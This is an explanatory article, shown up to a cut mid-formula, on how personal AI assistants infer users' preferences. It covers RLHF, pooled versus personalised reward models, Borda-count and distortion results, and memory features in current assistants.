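# How personal AI assistants infer what their users want, and whose preferences they should serve

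## What an assistant must learn about its user

A personal AI assistant is software that carries out tasks for one person, such as answering questions, drafting and sending messages, keeping a calendar, searching files and, increasingly, operating other programs. The best-known assistants of 2026, among them OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Apple's Siri AI, run on large language models, which are networks that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Such a model starts with a great deal of general knowledge but no information about a new user, who then tells it only part of what they want. The assistant has to work out the rest for each user, because a good answer for one is often a bad one for another.

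The technical problem is how to use limited evidence to make a reasonable guess about what a user wants. Even a correct guess may not settle what the assistant should do, which is also a question of values. The user may be mistaken about their own interests, or may want something that harms another person or that the company behind the assistant forbids.

### Two users, one instruction

Ana and Ben each get an email from a colleague asking to move Thursday's ten o'clock meeting to the afternoon, and each tells their assistant to "deal with" it. Ana wants to approve anything that goes out in her name, while Ben wants the assistant to move the meeting and send him a short note afterwards.

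"Deal with it" leaves open whether the meeting should move, what time it should move to, whether it matters that the only free slot comes straight after a two-hour budget review, and whether a third attendee needs to know. It also leaves open whether the assistant should reply before checking with the user, how formal it should be, and whether today's answer applies to the next such request. A wish about how to be helped, like Ana's wish to see the draft, is an interaction preference.

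Ana and Ben wrote the same words, so the assistant can't tell from the words alone that they want different things. Asking is exactly right for Ana, but Ben handed the task over so that he wouldn't have to think about it, and a question gives part of it back to him. Still, asking Ben needlessly is a smaller error than sending Ana's email without showing it to her. The question takes Ben perhaps twenty seconds. The email is hard to take back, and if it accepts a time Ana can't make, she has to write a second, more awkward one. An assistant that knows nothing about either of them should therefore probably ask, but it should learn to stop asking Ben well before six months have passed.

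### Preferences and the evidence for them

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome or response above another in a given context. The definition includes context because rankings change with it. For example, Ben is happy to let the assistant move a meeting with a colleague, but he may well want to see its draft reply to an email from his largest client.

A stated preference is one the user puts into words, such as "show me before you send." A revealed preference is one an observer infers from what the user does. The two can differ. Suppose Ana asks to approve every email and then approves forty in a row, each within two seconds. Her quick approvals could mean that she no longer needs the check, or that the drafts were good and she still wants the power to stop the next one.

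To compute with preferences, researchers represent them with a reward function, which assigns numbers to outcomes or responses and gives the preferred option the higher number. Ana's reward function might give 2 to a reply she approved and 0 to the same reply sent without her approval. The numbers are only a way to represent her preferences, and researchers don't assume that she has them in her head.

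An assistant gets its evidence about those numbers from several kinds of signal:

- Instructions can cover situations that have not come up yet, which makes them unusually valuable. They are also incomplete, and people write them without foreseeing every case to which the words will apply.
- Choices, such as a pick between two drafts or three proposed times, show which of the available options the user ranked higher. A single choice does not show by how much. If both drafts are bad the user may still pick one, and the draft they would have loved leaves no trace because the assistant never offered it.
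- Edits hold more detail. If Ana changes "No problem!" to "That is fine", the assistant has her preferred wording in front of it. It does not have her reason, which might be a dislike of exclamation marks or a dislike of this colleague.
- Corrections usually arrive after something has gone wrong, so they cover the mistakes that users notice. Their scope is the hard part. "Don't book me on Thursday afternoon" could mean this Thursday or every Thursday.
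- Ratings give a verdict on a whole response without showing which part earned it. One person's four stars are another's two, and a pleasing answer can collect a thumbs-up that an accurate one would not.
- Silence costs the user nothing, so there is plenty of it, and it is the hardest signal to read. Ben doesn't reply to the report that his meeting has moved because he is content. Ana might not reply because she hasn't seen it yet.

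People do all of these things in a hurry, out of habit, or because a button is under their thumb. To infer preferences from behaviour, an assistant's developers must assume something about how preferences produce behaviour.

### From choices to numbers

For choices between two options the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of option A. The chance that the person chooses A over B is then

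P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. If A's reward is one unit higher than B's, the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal, 88% when A's is two units higher, and 95% when it is three units higher. Adding ten to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

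The formula predicts choices from rewards, but the assistant has to infer rewards from choices. Suppose Ben values "do it and report" either one unit more or one unit less than "ask me first", and the two possibilities start out equally likely. Each time he chooses "do it and report" over "ask me first", the odds that he values it more rise by a factor of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. Three such choices bring the odds to roughly 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%. This calculation treats the three choices as independent evidence, which they are not if Ben just taps whichever button is on top.

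Most behaviour is not a pick between two options, so researchers also use a more general version, the noisily rational model. It assumes that a person takes better actions more often than worse ones, with errors that grow rarer as they become more costly:

P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action)

The probability of each action is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. β (beta) represents how reliably the person picks what is better for them. Suppose Ben answers the email himself and has three possible replies, worth 2, 1 and 0 to him. With β = 1, he sends the best reply 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. With β = 3, he sends the best one 95% of the time, and with β = 0 he picks at random. With only two actions and β = 1, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

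The probability of each choice depends on β and the values only through their product. Doubling all the values and halving β leaves every probability the same, so an assistant cannot use choices alone to tell a careless user with strong preferences from an attentive user with mild ones. The model also assumes that users are always more likely to choose a better option than a worse one. If Ben regularly accepts a default that he would reject after a moment's thought, an assistant that applies the formula will conclude that he likes the default.

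### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers apply the Bradley-Terry model long before Ana or Ben signs up. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score highly on a measure of quality learned from human judgements. Developers normally start with a language model that has already learned to imitate examples of good responses, then proceed in three steps.

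1. They collect comparisons. The model produces two or more responses to the same request, and a person marks which one is better.
2. They train a reward model, a second network that takes a request and a response and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Where the network already scores the preferred response one unit higher, it gave a 73% probability to what the rater did, and the adjustment is small. Where it has the pair the wrong way round by one unit, the push is about 2.7 times as strong.
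3. They train the assistant against those scores. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty when the assistant drifts too far from the model they started with, because the reward model is a poor guide to text unlike anything the raters judged.

The standard reward model receives the request and the response but no information about who is asking, so it combines the judgments of raters who think like Ana and raters who think like Ben into one score. Training on that score gives the assistant a default way of behaving. To treat Ana and Ben differently, the assistant needs information about each of them when they use it.

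### What assistants could draw on in late 2026

The supply of that information has grown quickly. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024, the feature depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember an upcoming trip, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has also assembled memories in the background from past chats, and in June 2026 OpenAI announced a more capable version of that process. Users no longer have to say that a fact is worth keeping, so ChatGPT now relies less on stated preferences and more on inferred ones. According to Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026), users can still type a correction, overwrite a passage of the stored summary or, for some items, tell ChatGPT not to mention the matter again.

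Anthropic made a similar move on 25 August 2026, when it joined the memory of Claude's chat to that of Claude Cowork, its agent for carrying out tasks on a computer. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* describes the feature as on by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts. Users can inspect and edit what Claude has stored, topic by topic, and according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs stay out of memory unless the user opts in. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Cowork to draft an update for their manager: Claude already has a record of who the manager is and how that person likes updates written. (Those are the manager's preferences, which the user has passed on.)

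Google and Apple hold much more than conversations. Google's Personal Intelligence lets Gemini draw on a user's Google account. *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that the feature began to reach free users in the United States on 17 March 2026 and is off until the user connects an app. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Contacts, Maps, Search, YouTube, Wallet and Photos among the sources. Depending on the user's settings, Google infers interests, relationships and past whereabouts from the photos, partly by matching the user's face with locations and times. If the user leaves the Keep Activity setting on, Google also trains its models on summaries and inferences drawn from connected apps, so what Gemini learns while serving Ana can affect its default behavior for everyone.

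Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on 8 June and gives 14 September as its release date. The assistant can search a user's messages, mail, files, photos and notes. Access is currently limited. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* describes a beta with a waiting list, open only to owners of an iPhone 15 Pro or a newer model.

These assistants can also act on what they find. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* lists the sample command "Move my 2pm meeting to Thursday", which is nearly Ana and Ben's case. In mid-August, Claude gained the ability to send email through Gmail (McNeal, 2026, *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat*). On 25 August, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT Plus and Pro users set up tasks that start whenever a Gmail message arrives. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, actions that require approval pause until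 the user has reviewed them. Ana would be glad of the pause, but Ben would find it a nuisance if it covered a routine reply about a meeting.

All this access helps an assistant a good deal in working out what to answer when told to "deal with it". If Ana has physiotherapy on Thursday afternoons, an assistant that can read her calendar can see the clash. An assistant that relies on memory of past chats might miss it, since medical appointments are the sort of thing Claude leaves out of memory by default. Access helps much less in deciding whether to reply before she has looked. Ten years of sent mail show how Ana writes to colleagues, but she wrote all of it herself, so it contains almost no evidence of whether she would mind an assistant writing in her name. OpenAI's examples of what ChatGPT might remember (that the user is a vegetarian, lives near San Francisco, or doesn't want to hear about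 someone called Stan) also concern what the assistant should say or recommend. An assistant learns whether it has permission to act mostly from what Ana tells it and how she reacts to what it does.

### Five views

There are at least five views about how an assistant should settle what to do, and real products mix them.

- Train one assistant on everyone's feedback, and give Ana and Ben alike the behaviour that scores best across all users together.
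- Fit a separate model of each user's preferences, so that the same draft or the same unprompted email can score well for Ben and badly for Ana.
- Build the assistant to stay uncertain about the user's goal, so that it treats everything the user does as evidence and asks or holds back when a mistake would cost more than a question.
- Let users say what they want, in standing instructions that they can read and change, and have the assistant follow those.
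- Serve the user's interests, or what the user would want after adequate information and reflection, even where that departs from the preferences their behaviour shows.

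## One assistant trained on everyone's feedback

A developer can decide what an assistant should do by training it once, on feedback from many people, and giving every user the result. New and long-time users who send the same message then get the same treatment. Developers already do this when they train with a pooled reward model, which scores a response without information about who asked for it, though memory and personal instructions can later make the assistant treat users differently.

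### The case for a shared standard

Ana and Ben want mostly the same things from an assistant. Both want the meeting moved to the right day, the colleague's name spelled correctly and no invented promises in the reply. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, separate fact from taste with two questions about phones. Raters should agree on the best answer to which smartphone company is the biggest, but they will split over which company makes the best phones. If the quality of an assistant depends mainly on accuracy and competence, a shared standard gives up little. (How much users really differ is a matter for measurement, which a later section covers.)

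An assistant also has far fewer comparisons from any one person than from all its users together. Suppose it has seen Ben choose ten times between "just do it" and "ask me first". His share of "just do it" choices can easily be off by 16 percentage points through luck. With ten thousand choices from many users, the typical error in the pooled share falls to half a point. So the pooled share is the better guess about Ben unless he differs from the average user by more than about 16 points. Park and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias, the error from treating Ben as average, and variance, the error from having too little data about him.

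Having only one model has other advantages. New users get its full quality immediately. A developer can test one set of behaviours before release, and any fault found on one account will be present on all of them. The company doesn't need to keep a file on Ana's habits that someone could steal. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) adds that a developer often can't observe what type of user is asking, and that a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety may matter more than catering to each person.

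A shared standard also leaves room for individual wishes, because users can put them in the prompt. If Ana writes "show me the draft first", her wish becomes part of the text that the reward model scores, and even raters with Ben's tastes would presumably mark down a response that ignored it. The same assistant can then treat Ana and Ben differently where they say what they want, and it follows the shared default for everything else.

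A little experimental evidence supports staying with one model. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, trained reward models on the judgements of 21 raters who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The pooled model picked the preferred summary in 52.1% of test cases. Splitting the raters into two groups, with a model for each, raised accuracy to 53.2% and 52.7%, a gain of about one point at best. But a coin flip would get 50%, so none of these models had learned much about the raters' preferences.

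### What pooling computes when users differ

Let A be "reply to the colleague, then report" and B be "show me the draft first". Suppose 70% of users are like Ben and prefer A by 1 unit of reward, and 30% are like Ana and prefer B by 4 units. (Ana's number is larger because an unwanted email costs her more than a needless question costs Ben.) Under the Bradley-Terry formula a user like Ben picks A 73.1% of the time and a user like Ana picks it 1.8% of the time. The comparisons reach the reward model without names, so A's overall share is

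0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

The model therefore scores A higher, by the logarithm of 0.517/0.483, or about 0.07. But the average of A's reward minus B's is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so users would be better off on average with B, even though training pushes the assistant towards A.

This happens because nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time. Ana already picks it in 98% of comparisons, so a stronger preference would barely change how often she picks it. If she preferred B by 40 units, A would still win 51.2% of the pooled comparisons. B has the higher average reward once users like Ana make up more than 20% of the population, but it wins most of the pooled comparisons only once they make up more than about 32%.

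A defender of pooling can fairly object that the 4 may only reflect Ana answering more carefully than Ben, with a higher β. Her preference may then be no stronger than his, in which case the 70% majority ought to win. To compare strength of preference between people, a developer has to assume something like an equal β for everyone, which the comparison data can't confirm.

Even a gap of 0.07 can noticeably change how often the assistant chooses A. In the standard formula, which Shirali and colleagues restate, training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(gap / w), where w is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If w is 0.1 and the assistant begins at even odds, the pooled gap of 0.07 leads it to choose A about two-thirds of the time. The average gap of −0.5 would have led it to choose B more than 99% of the time.

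### Why the result is a Borda count

The same thing happens with many possible responses, and it has a name in voting theory. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model. The rater's identity is the obvious case. They prove that with hidden context, standard reward-model training ranks responses by their Borda count:

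BC(a) = the average, over all responses b, of the chance that a random rater prefers a to b

In the voting rule of that name, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower. Training leads the reward model to rank responses the same way. It raises a response's score when the model predicts fewer wins than the response received from raters, and lowers the score when the model predicts more. The adjustments stop when predicted and actual wins match. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the response with more wins therefore ends up with the higher score.

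Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

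Shirali and colleagues have a milder case that is closer to a personal assistant's daily work. A third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average, but it has the highest Borda count because it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons. The assistant therefore learns to write medium summaries, even though hardly anyone likes them much.

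The ranking also depends on which responses the developer shows raters, even with unlimited data. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, the winner changes when a third response goes from 2% to 4% of the responses sampled. They found a similar reversal in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the third of four answers first, while average reward favoured "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each answer came up for comparison changed the Borda winner. The survey shows that the two rules can disagree on real opinions, but it is less relevant to assistants because people don't need to share a single answer about which car to buy.

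The best defence of the pooled ranking comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves. They prove that it matches the ranking by average reward when users' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. Disagreement of that kind is symmetric, so it cancels out. Ana and Ben's case doesn't meet this condition, because many users lean mildly one way and a few lean strongly the other. The pooled ranking also gets the top response right when all users have the same favourite, however much they disagree about the rest. The favourite wins at least as often as any other response would against each possible rival, so it has the top Borda count. Many factual requests are probably like this.

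A rule that plays down extreme preferences may also have an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme ones could be quite dangerous. Every voting rule has some fault, as a later section explains, so a known fault in the Borda count isn't enough reason to reject it. The comparison with voting also has limits. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head, but it also cites Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's caution that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast space of related outputs and changes as developers collect more data.

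### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the single shared model. Distributional preference learning gives each response a spread of possible scores in place of one number. In one version the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

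where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version outputs a probability for each of several fixed score levels. A wide spread suggests that something the model can't see, such as who is rating, changes how good the response is.

They tried this on preference data from Anthropic in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, after removing the labels that showed which was which. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into harmful output, and counted how often each one scored the harmful response above a safe one. A standard model did so 52.4% of the time when trained on the helpfulness half, 3.7% when trained on the harmlessness half, and 25.1% when trained on everything. The version with fixed score levels did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked responses by their mean score, but 13.4% when it ranked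 them by the bottom 1% of their score distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model trained on everything.

So the gain came from combining the spread with caution, and helpfulness fell slightly. The experiment tested reward models on pairs of responses but did not use them to train an assistant. The hidden context was the labelling task, not the user's identity.

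In Ana and Ben's case, the method could show a developer that "reply, then report" is a fine response for some users and a bad one for others. A cautious developer would then make "show me the draft first" the default. The method would need patterns across many comparisons to show this, not just the comparisons of A against B, because a population of nearly indifferent users would also produce a 51.7% win rate. Ranking by the bottom 1% also has a drawback, because a response that two users in a hundred detest does badly no matter how much the others like it.

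### Average reward as the target

If an assistant must behave the same way for everyone, its developer needs a rule for combining users' rewards. Shirali and colleagues argue for the plain average. They reason that adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't change that person's choices, so those choices can't reveal it, and a sensible rule's result shouldn't depend on it.

Many attractive rules fail this test. Take the rule "pick the response whose worst-off type of user does best". Give Ben rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, and give Ana 0 for A and 4 for B. Add 10 to both of Ana's rewards and the rule picks A, because the lowest reward is then 1 under A and 0 under B. Add the 10 to Ben's rewards instead and it picks B. No choice that either of them could make would show which version is right. The average prefers B by half a unit in both cases, given the 70/30 split. Shirali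 and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, the only rules that combine the types' rewards for each response and pass the test are weighted sums. Equal weight for each person gives the average. (The Borda count gives consistent answers too, but it falls outside the proof because it scores a response partly by its rivals, which is why it is so sensitive to what raters get to compare.)

The proof covers only what a developer can do with users' choices alone, and it doesn't show that the average is fair. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off user can still do so with other evidence that puts Ana's and Ben's rewards on a common scale, such as evidence of how much trouble an unapproved email causes.

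An average is also easier to manipulate if raters report how strongly they feel. Park and colleagues note that people on rating sites may give extreme scores to pull the overall result towards their own view. Asking raters only which response they prefer limits this, though Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters can have reason to misreport under the Borda count as well.

The larger difficulty is that anonymous comparisons don't determine the average preference. A 51.7% win rate for A fits both a population in which everybody prefers A by 0.07 and the 70/30 population, in which B is better by 0.5 on average. More data of the same kind would make the 51.7% more precise but couldn't distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this for raters who always choose what they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any preference model in which the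 chance of choosing an option changes smoothly with its reward.

Knowing that two answers came from the same person helps the developer tell the two populations apart. If each rater answers the A-or-B question twice, on separate occasions, the two answers match 50% of the time in the population where everyone is nearly indifferent. In the 70/30 population they match 71% of the time, because users like Ana almost always say B. The developer can therefore learn how much users differ without identifying any of them.

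Shirali and colleagues use paired labels to estimate the variance of the reward gap across users, and then correct the formula that links rewards to choices:

P(A over B) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × V

Here σ is the logistic function, σ″ its second derivative, m the average reward gap and V the variance. In the example, m is −0.5 and V is 5.25. The uncorrected formula predicts that A wins 37.8% of comparisons, while the corrected one predicts 52.9%, close to the true 51.7%. A model trained with the correction can therefore fit data in which A wins narrowly and still assign B the higher average reward. The correction is an approximation and can be poor when preferences vary more widely.

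This helps the shared standard, since a developer who keeps a random identifier for each rater already has the data the correction needs. Reaching the average exactly requires far more. Shirali and colleagues study methods that train the assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They found a training objective that produces the right policy, meaning the right probability for each response, if every type of user answers every comparison. But it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and they prove that no objective of this kind can use the others. To learn from those as well, a developer would have to train individual reward models and average them, which takes extra training and storage.

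### How much a pooled assistant can lose

These examples show that pooling can pick the wrong response. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) sets limits on how bad the result can get. It assumes that each response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and that users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same β. The distortion of a training method is the best average utility that any single policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half the average utility that the best policy would give them.

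When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The proof constructs a population for which every method fails. A small minority gives one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The majority gives the special response 0 and every other response a tiny positive utility. With the right group sizes, every response wins exactly half its comparisons, so the data don't show which response is special, even though its average utility is D times as high as any other's.

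RLHF can do worse than D. If nothing holds the assistant close to its starting model, Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most D², and that for large β it is at least about β, or twice the minimum. Their formulas give these values:

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | D, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee | D², the ceiling for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
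| 0.5 | 62% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |

Less reliable choices lead to smaller losses. When choices are noisy, the chance of choosing a response rises almost in a straight line with its utility, so averaging choices is nearly the same as averaging utilities. Reliable choosers, like Ana, hide the strength of their preferences. Her case fits the last row, where β = 4, so Ben's gap of 1 unit is a utility difference of 0.25 and Ana's gap is a difference of 1. Average utility is 0.175 under A and 0.3 under B, a ratio of 1.71.

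The bounds get much worse once the developer limits how far the assistant may move from its starting model, as developers normally do. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues show this with three responses, a, b and c. Most users love c, like a slightly and don't care for b, while a tiny minority loves only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c. Because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher score than a. But the starting model almost never produces c, and the limit keeps it that way. The assistant is left with a and b, and it favors b, which almost nobody wants.

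That construction depends on raters comparing responses very different from those the starting model tends to write. In ordinary RLHF, the model being trained often writes the responses that raters see, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be in that case. Developers who reuse comparisons of an older model's responses have more reason to worry about this distortion.

A developer can also keep one shared assistant and change the training method. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds D, with or without the limit on movement. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. Nash learning would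 not help Ana, however, because with only A and B to choose from, A wins 51.7% of comparisons and so is chosen again.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives some idea of the loss outside contrived worst cases. The study used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, simulated one comparison per person in the training set, and measured distortion within six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. A single policy from Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in its worst-served group, compared with 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random. Pooled training had raised average utility over the whole population but lowered it for several groups. A policy that could take group membership into account reduced the distortion to 1.08. Coffee is almost purely a matter of taste, so a defender of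 pooling could expect smaller losses on requests that have a right answer.

Distortion also leaves out one loss, because it compares the assistant only with the best policy that treats everyone alike. If every user got the option they preferred, the average gain over giving everyone A would be 1.2 units, since 30% of users would each gain 4. Switching the shared default from A to B recovers 0.5 of that. The other 0.7 is what users like Ben lose by having to approve drafts they never wanted to see, and combining feedback better can't recover it while everyone has the same default. Ben can recover his share by writing an instruction, if he thinks to write one.

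## A separate model of each user's preferences

A per-user reward model can recover what users like Ben lose under a shared default. It takes a description of the user as input, along with the request and the response, so the assistant can treat Ana and Ben differently before either has written an instruction.

With separate models, the developer also doesn't need to put Ana's and Ben's rewards on a common scale, because the assistant only compares Ana's score for one response with her score for another.

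### The case for personal training

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. The losses to people with minority tastes also add up across preferences. If users split 60/40 on each of three unrelated preferences, such as directness, length and formality, an assistant that follows the majority on each suits only about 22% of users on all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

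Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and nobody loses. That is true only if the personal model is at least as accurate as the pooled one for users with majority tastes, and if adapting to a user doesn't damage the assistant's other abilities. She cites as evidence gains of 15–30% over unpersonalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text tasks. But LaMP is weak evidence for per-user reward models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that it suits methods that put a user's own past writing into the prompt, not methods that learn from a user's comparisons.

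One objection is that hundreds of millions of people already use pooled assistants and seem content. Gârbacea replies that these people have never tried the alternative, and that average satisfaction hides the users the default suits badly. Both points are fair, but they show only that satisfaction figures can't settle the matter. Blind comparisons between personalised and ordinary responses would be better evidence.

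Critics also say that preferences shift with mood and context, so a personal model would fit noise. Gârbacea thinks some preferences, such as those about style or technical level, are fairly stable, while the amount of detail or risk a user wants rightly depends on the situation. A per-user model can account for such changes because its score depends on the request as well as the user.

### Weights on shared features

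Training a whole reward model on one person's choices takes far more choices than most people will ever make. Most methods therefore share the bulk of the model between users and keep a small part personal. The simplest version is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here x is the request, y is the response and u is the user. φ(x, y) (phi) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the response and are the same for everyone. w_u is user u's list of weights, one per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The developer learns φ from all users' comparisons, and can then estimate w_u for a new user from that user's comparisons alone.

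Let the first feature measure how much of the task the assistant finishes by itself, and the second how many chances the user gets to step in. Suppose there are two equally common types of user. Ben's type has weights w₁ = (2, −1) and Ana's has w₂ = (−1, 2). A new user picks a response that is one unit higher than the alternative on the first feature and equal on the second. That response is worth 2 units more to Ben's type and 1 unit less to Ana's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Ben's type makes this choice 88% of the time and Ana's type 27%, so

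P(w₁ given the choice) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.77

A second choice of the same kind raises the probability from 0.77 to 0.91, and a third raises it to 0.97.

How much the assistant can learn from a choice depends heavily on which responses it offers. If one response is a unit higher on the first feature and the other is a unit higher on the second, each type prefers its favourite by 3 units, and a single choice raises the probability of the type that favours the chosen response from 0.50 to 0.95. The assistant learns nothing about the user's type if one response is a unit higher on both features, because both types prefer it by 1 unit.

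The weights are hard to interpret. Large weights may only mean that the user chooses reliably (a high β), and training doesn't name the features. A developer can also change the features and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any reward. So Ben's file will contain a few numbers, with no label showing that he dislikes being asked.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) use this formula to infer a user's weights from only 10 of that user's responses. Human evaluators preferred the personalised output to the default output of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 67% of comparisons.

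*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a blend of a few prototype users. In one version, the response gets a score for each prototype, and the user's reward is a weighted average of those scores. This is the factored formula with the prototypes' scores as features and nonnegative weights that add up to one. With K prototypes, the developer stores K numbers for each new user.

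Having a blend of preferences is different from being a user whose type is uncertain. A person who is half Ana's type and half Ben's has weights of (0.5, 0.5) and mildly likes both features. If the assistant instead gives each type a probability of 0.5, the user may well have strong preferences that the assistant doesn't know yet. Asking that user what they want is much more useful than asking someone whose tastes really are balanced.

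Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts. They replaced the raters' own preferences with simulated ones, in which a majority of users preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. PAL predicted 92.8% of choices by users in its training data, and 91.6% of choices by new users after ten comparisons each. P-RLHF, a method developed by Li and colleagues, did about as well on known users (91%) but reached only 55% on new ones, for whom it uses a generic profile. However, the simulated users had exactly two tastes and PAL had two prototypes, so the experiment shows that PAL can find such a structure where it exists, but not that real people's preferences have it.

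### How different the training users must be

Sharing features works well only if the users in the training data differ in the right ways. Suppose they are all like Ben. If a response goes up by 1 on the first feature and by 2 on the second, their reward changes by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so their choices provide no evidence of whether the model measures that combination correctly. An error in measuring it does no harm until Ana signs up, because the same change raises her reward by −1 + 4 = 3.

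Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this idea into a formal condition. Taken together, the users' weights must cover every direction in feature space in which an error could change the best response for someone. A sufficient test uses the matrix

G = the average, over all users, of w_u w_uᵀ

If G has full rank, every direction of error is visible to at least some users. G doesn't have full rank if all users are like Ben, but it does if some are like Ben and others are like Ana. An error of (1, 2) is invisible to Ben but visible to Ana, and the reverse is true of (2, 1).

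Kang measures success by regret, the reward that users lose when the assistant's top-ranked response isn't their favourite. If the diversity condition holds, a simple learner that keeps refitting its model to all past choices has bounded total regret, however long it runs. If the condition fails, Kang proves that total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions for every learner in a broad class.

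These results assume that every user's best response beats all others by at least some fixed margin. This is a strong assumption, because an assistant often has to choose between responses that are nearly tied. The results also seem to depend heavily on it, since when two candidate models give every user almost the same scores, the margin alone prevents them from recommending different responses. Kang's theorem for a fixed dataset doesn't list diversity among its conditions. The theorems also cover a fixed set of users, so they don't strictly apply to a newcomer like Ana. I would therefore treat the diversity condition as good advice about whom to recruit as raters, not as a strict test of whether the method will succeed.

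Kang's experiments are simulations. In the main one, ten simulated users made choices over 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices each, far more than Ben will ever make about his email. Nearly all the regret came early. Kang acknowledges that the evidence from language models is mixed, citing a 2025 paper by Rezk and colleagues in which unpersonalised models often matched or beat personalised ones.

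### Learned descriptions of a user

The factored formula can represent a user only as a weighted sum of features. A more flexible approach is to feed a numerical description of the user into the language model and let training determine how the model uses it. P-RLHF does this with an embedding, a block of numbers that the model receives in front of the request as if it were a few extra words. In the basic version, user i's embedding is

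e_i = e_0 + o_i

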